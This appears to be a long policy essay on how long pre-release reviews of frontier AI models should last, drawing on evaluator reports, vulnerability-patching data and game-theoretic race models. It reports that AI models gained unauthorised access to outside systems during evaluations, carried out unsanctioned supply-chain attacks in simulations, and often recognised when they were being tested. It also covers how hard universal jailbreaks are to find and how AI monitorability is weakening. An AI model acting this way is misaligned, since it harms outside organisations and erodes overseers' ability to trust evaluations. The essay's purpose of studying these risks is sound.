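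METR's published criticisms in 2026 have been more about evidence than about how long reviews last. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly accepted Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, but METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a separate document, in which Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with that conclusion based on the document's evidence alone. The document relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that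 the model had automated any key field.

If the most persuasive evidence comes from millions of people using a model, a longer closed review can't supply it, and the case for releasing sooner gets stronger. But relying on that evidence makes the public part of the experiment. This is tolerable if the likely failures are small and the developer can withdraw the model. It is a poor way to find out whether a model can do something catastrophic, or whether an open-weight model is safe.

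### Problems that surfaced late

Several serious problems were discovered long after any review window would have closed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cyber evaluation. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the open internet. Anthropic discovered the incident in August. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed the set that contained this one, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

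The company's August report also disclosed a gap in one of its misuse classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

Neither discovery needed seven or eleven months of work, although the dates alone suggest that a 90-day review would have been no better than a 30-day one in either case. The January incident was in the transcripts all along. Anthropic's own search had missed it, and the company found it while gathering material to share with METR in response to an outside request. An evaluator could have made that request in the first week of a review.

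Reviewers may need more time to judge a model's risk, as well as to discover new problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive access to private data and published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. In this case, a longer review might well have changed what people knew at the time of release.

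During a longer review, evaluators may also get a stronger version of the model to test. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it, against three for the earlier checkpoint, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference. But the later checkpoint also broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. An evaluator who had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have understated the risk.

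All these cases are a biased sample. A flaw that testers find on day three and the developer fixes on day five may get a line in a system card, while one that surfaces after seven months gets its own report. Nobody has published a count of problems by the day testers found them. Such a count would show how quickly the returns from more testing fall, and it is probably the most useful missing evidence on how long a review should last.

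The closest substitute for data on what longer testing finds is the time experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. In a one-hour test, they would have found the first jailbreak but missed the second.

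If safeguards improved by that factor once more, the same search would take nearly 300 hours. That is just over seven working weeks for one expert, or about a week and a half for a team of five, so a 14-day window would become tight. There are two reasons to doubt that the time will rise this much. The six hours for GPT-5.5 show no such increase, although they concerned cyber misuse and so aren't directly comparable. In February AISI also published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could cut the labour again. So far the searches have taken up only a small part of any proposed window, and most of the calendar time goes on the repairs and retests that follow.

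### What more days cannot fix

More time does not fix some weaknesses in a review, such as limited access. METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October, 67 days after the company released the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic promised evaluators deeper access.

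Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Another month with the same document would hardly have changed these conclusions.

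More access helps reviewers, but only up to a point. METR saw a great deal of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions.

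The methods are also immature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She added that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training has taught models to game them. She thinks the field needs far more published evidence before anyone can verify a company's claims. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November that models' research ability is getting harder to measure too (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A longer wait before each launch won't solve these problems, though years of research might.

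Evaluators can also have to suspend testing. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. It could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic published its results for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, during the pause. A 30-day review window entirely within the pause would have ended without AISI's highest-risk cyber tests, even if the developer had been willing to have them run.

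Some models also suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of how it behaves. This does not mean that the model behaved differently as a result, but good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026) and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

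Repeating a test doesn't help if the model suspects it is being tested, because every run has the same flaw. Evaluators could use extra time to build more realistic tests, but disguising a test is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment in April, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research, despite countermeasures. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

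A review before release can also start too late. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If a model could do damage inside the company building it, evaluators who arrive for the last 30 or even 90 days miss much of the period when that could happen.

### Whether the risks are known categories

Klaas Meinke of Hadrian defended a 30-day review by arguing that the risks fall into known categories. The evidence on hacking ability largely supports him. AISI ran its hardest test in four days, and the schedule above leaves time for a repair and a retest within 30 days.

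But much depends on his condition that a framework already exists. The framework for one simulated network took five months to build, and the first new models tested on it beat it every time. Tests can keep going out of date even when a category of risk has been known for years. Testing can also leave the level of risk uncertain. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out its highest cyber risk level, "Critical", so the company scaled up the testing of its safeguards.

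Two other security executives SC Media interviewed saw a broader problem than Meinke did. John Watters of iCOUNTER called 30 days a reasonable starting point but thought technical tests were not enough. He argued that evaluators also need to understand how attackers would use a model at scale and how much faster it would make them. Answering those questions requires a different kind of study. Diana Kelley of Noma Security raised an objection that applies to a review of any length. She thought even a 90-day review would be only one checkpoint, because the risks change after release as customers connect a model to their own data and systems.

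The Mythos 5 incident is a harder case for Meinke. Attacking other people's systems is hacking, one of his known categories, but evaluators had mostly tested whether a model could hack when told to. In this incident, the model went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations. On 28 September, 55 days after its first report of the incident, AISI reported on a new evaluation of a closely related danger. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. If AISI began this work in response to the incident, it took nearly two months to develop the test and report the results, which is too long for a 30-day review but would fit within a 90-day one.

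Meinke named bioweapons, hacking and foreign policy threats, but not loss of control. METR found Anthropic's evidence weakest for that risk, and METR's reassurance rested mainly on the July models' limited capabilities. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, whether the review lasts 14 days or 90.

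## How long defenders need to repair what a model can attack

When a developer releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Attackers need only one flaw they can exploit, whereas defenders have to get a patch onto every machine that runs the software. The second argument for a long review window is that defenders need the model before attackers do, for long enough to repair the software it could be used to attack.

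Attackers already work quickly once a flaw is public. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), so most attackers seem to have moved this quickly without AI.

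### The head start with Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders such a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It warned on the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that restricting access to the model ["sounds necessary"](Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds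 necessary to me*).

Amodei later said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he thought the wait had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Many partners had been using the model for only "several weeks" when the project launched in April, so they had perhaps three months with it before general release, less than the four Anthropic had.

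The wait also ended for reasons that had little to do with repairs. Anthropic explained in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was holding the models back because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It released them once it had stronger cyber safeguards, although most of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed. The four months are therefore a poor estimate of how long repairs take.

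### From a flaw to an installed patch

Finding flaws now takes less time than repairing them. Within about six weeks of the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of which were high or critical.

Validation is much slower, because someone has to reproduce each suspected flaw and judge how serious it is. Anthropic pays six security firms to do this for open-source software. Its dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had sent reports of another 3,225 without this check, which left roughly 28,000 waiting. Even if the firms did all their reviews in the seven months after the launch, clearing the rest at that pace would take more than two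 and a half years. Many may be duplicates, which would shorten the queue.

Once a flaw is reported, the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to deal with it. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects by November, and maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May. If reports haven't been validated, maintainers have to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

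According to Anthropic's May report, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. By the time of the report, though, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it is too low because it leaves out the slowest cases.

The November figures look worse, though analysts disagree about the counting method. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Between September and November, the number of fixes rose by only 15, while Anthropic added 11,813 candidate flaws.

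Anthropic's dashboard shows a higher total of 629 patched flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. The higher number seems the better measure of repair, but it is only one in eight of the flaws reported.

Neither count includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, which may well go faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that customers had used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Careful checking may also help. KIberblick, a small scanning project that verifies every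 flaw before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, though the sample is tiny and the figure is self-reported.

Installing patches takes longest. Verizon's 2026 report, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 for others. Moody's data came from February 2026, before Project Glasswing, so the times may have changed.

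A rough timeline for one flaw, found on the day defenders get the model, shows how these steps add up:

| Step | Time for the step | Day reached |
|---|---|---|
| Someone confirms and reports the flaw | 7 days (assumption) | 7 |
| The maintainers release a patch | 14 days (Anthropic) | 21 |
| Median installation, Verizon's figure | 43 days (CyberScoop) | 64 |
| Median installation, Moody's figure for exploited flaws | 87 days (Poireault) | 108 |
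| Median installation, Moody's figure for other flaws | 107 days (Poireault) | 128 |

A 14-day head start ends a week before the patch exists, and a 30-day one leaves nine days to install it. Ninety days is enough for the median installation by Verizon's figure, but not by either of Moody's figures. The last row is probably the closest match, since attackers are not yet known to exploit a flaw that defenders have found in private. These totals are rough because they add averages to medians. They also leave out the wait for validation, which could last longer than any of the proposed windows.

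### Why disclosure deadlines are getting shorter

Security researchers have long set deadlines for a related problem, the repair of software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, which gives the maker both time to repair it and a reason to hurry. The customary deadline is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had followed a *90+30 policy* since 2021. A maker had 90 days to release a patch, and if it met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. A patch on day 47, for example, meant publication on day 77.

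In November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days and announced that the 90-day deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and use a patch to work out how to attack machines that haven't installed it. She treats the time between a patch and an attack as close to zero.

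Three days later Anthropic cut its 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason: when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company reports that the rate of such rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. Anthropic's ledger lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. They are therefore not evidence that outsiders found the same flaws, although Garrity saw them as a sign of rediscovery.

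The main justification for the shorter deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret as long. Repairs have not necessarily become faster, so the deadlines alone do not support a 30-day review window. Project Zero is phasing in its change because software makers warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws, and that some makers might stop trying to meet a deadline they could not keep. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Both policies suggest that many makers could not reliably finish repairs within 30 days in late 2026.

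Anthropic's policy is to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it, whereas Project Zero thinks such a wait creates a false sense of secrecy. If Project Zero is right, repairs made during a review window also create a risk, because attackers with older models can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes.

There is little evidence that the 90 days in the May draft of the executive order came from the old disclosure deadline, which was the same length. In an analysis of the cut from 90 to 30 days, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy discusses it as a way to reduce the burden on developers and does not mention disclosure deadlines. The cut also came five months before Project Zero and Anthropic announced cuts to their disclosure deadlines. Moreover, a disclosure deadline runs from the report of one flaw, whereas the order's period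 covers a whole model whose flaws nobody has yet looked for.

### Who gets the head start under the order

Trusted partners must wait until the government's 30 days are over, so most of the people who could repair widely used software cannot use the model to find flaws in their own code during that time. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave software makers access while it was still discussing the model with the government.

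A longer government phase could therefore slow repairs. Under the May draft, software makers might have waited 90 days for access instead of 30. If the general release date were fixed, each extra day for the government would leave the partners one day less. The change from 90 days to 30 may have helped repairs outside government, if the partner phase is long enough.

The government can avoid some of this problem by passing on the flaws it finds. Section 2 of the White House order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches come first. If it works, software makers wouldn't need the model to start repairs during the government's 30 days. But they would depend on government staff to validate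 the findings, and Project Glasswing got stuck at validation.

### The case for releasing sooner

Holding a model back also keeps it from most defenders. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A company outside the group cannot use the model to check its own code, however urgent its problems. The 2,100 patches made with Opus 4.7 show how much defenders can do with a model already on the market. The objection is weaker for a small hospital or bank that mainly runs other people's software, because it benefits when its suppliers have the model early and its own difficulty is installing the patches.

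Competing developers shorten the time defenders have to make repairs before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By October, it judged that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Once attackers can use a comparable model, holding back the first one mostly hinders defenders.

Patching also never finishes, so a government that waited for defenders to clear the backlog would never allow a release. In *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, Zorz (2026) reports that between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws across 1,293 firms were at least 90 days old. These figures exaggerate the delay because they leave out flaws that firms fixed quickly.

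Defenders do not need to repair every flaw. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attackers concentrate on a small share of flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. A short head start could therefore prevent much of the harm if defenders used it to repair the flaws attackers will use. Those flaws are hard to identify in advance, because a model that makes attacks easier may lead attackers to exploit flaws they previously ignored.

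### What a fixed number of days can secure

A fixed review period can guarantee that defenders start before attackers do. Thirty days with the model is long enough for a software maker to search its most important code, confirm the worst flaws and patch some of them. The makers of browsers and cloud services benefit most, since they write their own patches and can often install them for their users. Thirty days allows time for little more than a warning and perhaps a patch for software that volunteers maintain or that thousands of separate organisations have to update. Ninety days would get more patches installed, but many machines would still be exposed when the model came out.

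Governments can require faster patching of their own machines. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch one flaw that attackers were already using, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). CISA could set the same deadline for the most serious flaws found during the order's 30 days, as long as patches existed. The order guarantees private companies no time with the model, so giving the companies that write and run most software a head start would also require a minimum length for the partner phase.

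## What models of racing predict about delay

Each extra day of review gives evaluators and defenders more time, but it also has disadvantages for the developer and its customers. The usual rule is to keep testing until the disadvantages of another day outweigh its benefits. This is simple to calculate for a developer with no competitors, but harder when there is a rival, because a developer that waits may lose its place to one that doesn't.

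### One developer without rivals

Suppose that a new AI model has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and that the flaw causes harm worth *H* if nobody finds it before release. Without any testing, the expected harm is *pH*. Suppose also that testers find the flaw, if it exists, at a rate *r* per day. With *r* = 0.1, they have about a one-in-ten chance each day of finding a flaw that has escaped them so far. The chance that they have still missed it after *T* days is exp(−*rT*), or about 25% after 14 days and 5% after 30. If each day of delay costs *c*, the total expected cost is

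*pH* exp(−*rT*) + *cT*.

The first term shrinks as testing goes on and the second grows. The first day of testing removes about *rpH* of expected harm. If that is less than *c*, even one day is not worth the wait, and the best length is zero. Otherwise testing should continue until the benefit of another day has fallen to *c*. The benefit has to shrink by a factor of *rpH*/*c*, and because it shrinks exponentially at rate *r*, this takes

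*T*\* = ln(*rpH*/*c*) / *r* days.

This example uses invented values of *p* = 0.05, *r* = 0.1 and *c* = $20 million. If the flaw would cause $10 billion of harm, the first day of testing prevents about $50 million of expected harm, 2.5 times its cost, and the best length is about 9 days. If the flaw would cause $100 billion of harm, the best length is about 32 days. Ten times the harm adds only 23 days because the best length depends on the logarithm of the harm.

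| Length of review | Expected cost if *H* = $10 billion | Expected cost if *H* = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | $500 million | $5,000 million |
| 14 days | $403 million | $1,513 million |
| 30 days | $625 million | $849 million |
| 90 days | $1,800 million | $1,801 million |

Choosing 30 days over 14 wastes $222 million if the harm is small and saves $664 million if it is large. If the two cases are equally likely, the average harm is $55 billion, which gives a review of about 26 days. That is longer than the midpoint between 9 and 32 days, so uncertainty about how bad a flaw could be is a reason to favor the longer review.

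A developer and a government can agree on all these numbers and still want reviews of different lengths. If the developer would bear only a tenth of a $100 billion loss, it would choose 9 days, although 32 days would be better for society as a whole. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect AI companies to spend too little on safety, partly because much of the harm would fall on people other than the companies and their customers.

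The cost *c* applies only to added delay. If the developer needs 21 days for its own launch work anyway and the review runs alongside it, the first 21 days of review add no delay. The best length then rises from 9 days to 21 in the $10 billion case and stays at 32 in the $100 billion case.

### Slow testers and flaws nobody can find

It seems natural to give slower testers more time, but this is only partly right. With the other numbers unchanged, the best length first rises and then falls as testing gets faster:

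| Chance of finding the flaw per day (*r*) | Average time to find it | Best length, *H* = $10 billion | Best length, *H* = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 0 days | 92 days |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 4 days | 51 days |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 9 days | 32 days |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |

Long reviews are worthwhile when testers are slow but still make progress and the possible harm is very large. Fast testers finish early, so they don't need a long review. Very slow testers achieve so little each day that waiting for them does more harm than good.

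For a flaw that testing cannot find, *r* is zero. Such a flaw adds the same expected harm whether the review lasts 14 days or 90, so it does not affect the best length. If half the risk in the $100 billion case came from such flaws, the best length would fall from 32 days to 25, because each day of testing would prevent half as much harm. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the tests may have a flaw of this kind. That possibility could be a good reason to limit the release, watch the model closely afterwards or not release it at all.

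The formula also treats every flaw as equally hard to find and assumes the developer fixes each one immediately. In practice, testers probably find the easy flaws first, so the benefit of further testing would fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

### A head start for defenders

The calculation so far leaves out what defenders could do with the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which a developer decides how many weeks defenders may use a new model before attackers get it. Each week, the defenders try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it, and the attackers try to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. Attackers can also work backwards from a released patch to the flaw.

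Because attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders, attacks become more frequent when both sides get a better model on the same day, and defenders barely benefit. A head start lets defenders ship patches first. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best head start fell to 12 weeks.

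Either figure would support a long wait, but both depend on weakly supported inputs. The language model GPT-5.1 supplied the success rates for each step by simulating five security experts. Landolt and colleagues could not get the cost of delay from public data, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best wait was neither zero nor the maximum. They warn that the game identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration.

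The advantage in this game comes from defenders having the model while attackers do not. Withholding it from both brings no benefit, which counts against the government-only phase of the June order.

### Adding a rival

Suppose company A has a model ready on day 0 and company B has a similar one ready on day 20. A common delay of 30 days moves the releases to days 30 and 50. A still comes first, by the same 20 days. A one-sided delay that binds only A has a different effect:

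| Delay for A only | A releases on | B releases on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | day 14 | day 20 | A is 6 days ahead |
| 30 days | day 30 | day 20 | A is 10 days behind |
| 90 days | day 90 | day 20 | A is 70 days behind |

A delay that applies only to the leading company reverses the order of release if it is longer than that company's lead. If both companies face review, the order reverses when the leader's review outlasts the other's by more than the lead. Under the American limit, officials could spend 30 days on A's model and 5 on B's. A would then lose its 20-day lead, even though the same rule covers both companies.

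The lead among frontier developers already changes often. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, although release dates are only a rough guide to who is ahead in capability. The paper also models two firms deciding when to release. They never release in the same month, and the lead alternates. If a release costs 0.4 to 0.8% of annual revenue, the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. If it costs 4 to 6%, the lead changes two or three times a year. A review that made each release more expensive would push firms towards fewer releases and longer leads, even if it applied to every firm equally.

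Rivals also reduce the harm that a delay can prevent, because attackers may find a substitute for the withheld model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats the time this takes as a waiting time that differs from one actor to another. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates at which those routes supply one add up. If an attacker would wait an average of 60 days for a rival's model and 120 for a stolen one, the average wait with both routes open is 40 days. A 14-day hold on the first model then delays this attacker by about 12 days on average. A 30-day hold delays the attacker by about 21 days and a 90-day hold by about 36, so the extra 60 days add only about 15 days of delay.

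### Why racing developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first formal model of this worry. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the hostility between teams.

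If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *μ* is the range over which abilities vary and *e* is how hostile the teams are to each other. With *μ* = 1, two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams were half as hostile, they would choose full safety.

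In this race, the risk of disaster for two hostile teams rises from 50% to 67% if they learn either their own abilities or each other's. A review that published detailed capability scores could therefore do harm. But if a rule made every team take the same extra precautions, all the teams' scores in the race would drop equally, so the same team would win with less risk of disaster.

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, treat safety as a problem of cooperation in which two companies each choose whether to develop carefully. Suppose, as an invented example, that each gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 12. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the outcome where both are careful. If a regulator fines carelessness by 3, a company does better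 by being careful as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. With a fine of 5, being careful is always better.

Askell and colleagues think liability and regulation of this kind explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. They admit that their argument depends on an advantage to being first, which may be weak in AI because a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and from how customers react.

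*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limited budget, which firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most tasks that people can do) must split between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. The market for frontier models may not be that crowded, but the result offers one explanation of why companies ask for rules while spending billions on the race, since a common constraint lets them slow down without falling behind.

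### When a rule helps and when it backfires

A rule can also slow a race that was not dangerous enough to need it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in *To regulate or not*. In their model, developers either follow safety procedures or ignore them. Those who ignore them work *s* times as fast but risk, with probability *p*ᵣ, a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

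In a short race for a large prize, careless developers win *s* times as fast but lose the prize with probability *p*ᵣ. The group does better if everyone is careful when *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) < 1, or equivalently when *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. But developers copy whoever is doing well, so they are careful only when *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when *p*ᵣ is between them. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway, and below 33%, enforcing caution makes the group worse off. In a very long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe behaviour is more common and some risk-taking may be worth encouraging.

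For a developer that needs 150 days to produce a model and could skip a review, a 14-day delay gives *s* = 1.09, a 30-day delay 1.2 and a 90-day delay 1.6. The risk of a setback would have to be above 9%, 17% and 38% respectively for the group to gain from the review, so a longer delay needs a greater risk to justify it. These thresholds are too high to guide policy, because the main version of the game counts only the developers' gains and losses. Counting harm to hospitals or power grids would lower them.

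Volunteers in the laboratory also react to their place in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players responded to what their opponent had just done. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type. Two players choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The unsafe choice always pays more in the round, but each one raises the chance of losing everything at the end. Such games cannot reproduce the pressures on a company with billions at stake. But the first study's result suggests that delaying only some developers could be dangerous, because one that falls behind because of a review may take more risks with its next model.

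Formal models differ on what happens when the leader slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model predicts that if one company convincingly commits to caution, its rivals will slow down too because they are under less pressure, according to the policy school where both work (UChicago Harris, 2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, they tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races on because it sees a chance to overtake. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause.

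The two results differ partly because a firm in the first model can adjust its caution a little at a time, while a state in the second must either race or stop. A 30-day review is closer to a small adjustment than to a moratorium, so the second result is a weak argument against such a review. The second result is a better argument against a long one-sided delay when the trailing country thinks the danger is small.

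### Delaying release without delaying research

A review window delays sales more than research. While evaluators test the finished model, the developer's staff can use it in their own work and train its successor. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster. In a 30-day window, the staff do what would have taken them 36 days without it. A rival with no such model gets no speedup, so the developer's research lead grows by 6 days before its product goes on sale. The rival can therefore release first even though the developer still has the more capable model.

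A delay still means lost sales, which leave the developer less money for computing power, and the developer learns nothing from customers in the meantime. If the reported limits on staff access under the American framework are strict, research would slow down too. But a delay also keeps the product away from competitors who would study it, which protects the developer's lead.

Hidden progress of this sort can make it harder for companies to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer worthwhile and both keep pace with safety research. In between,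 either outcome can last, because each firm is willing to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

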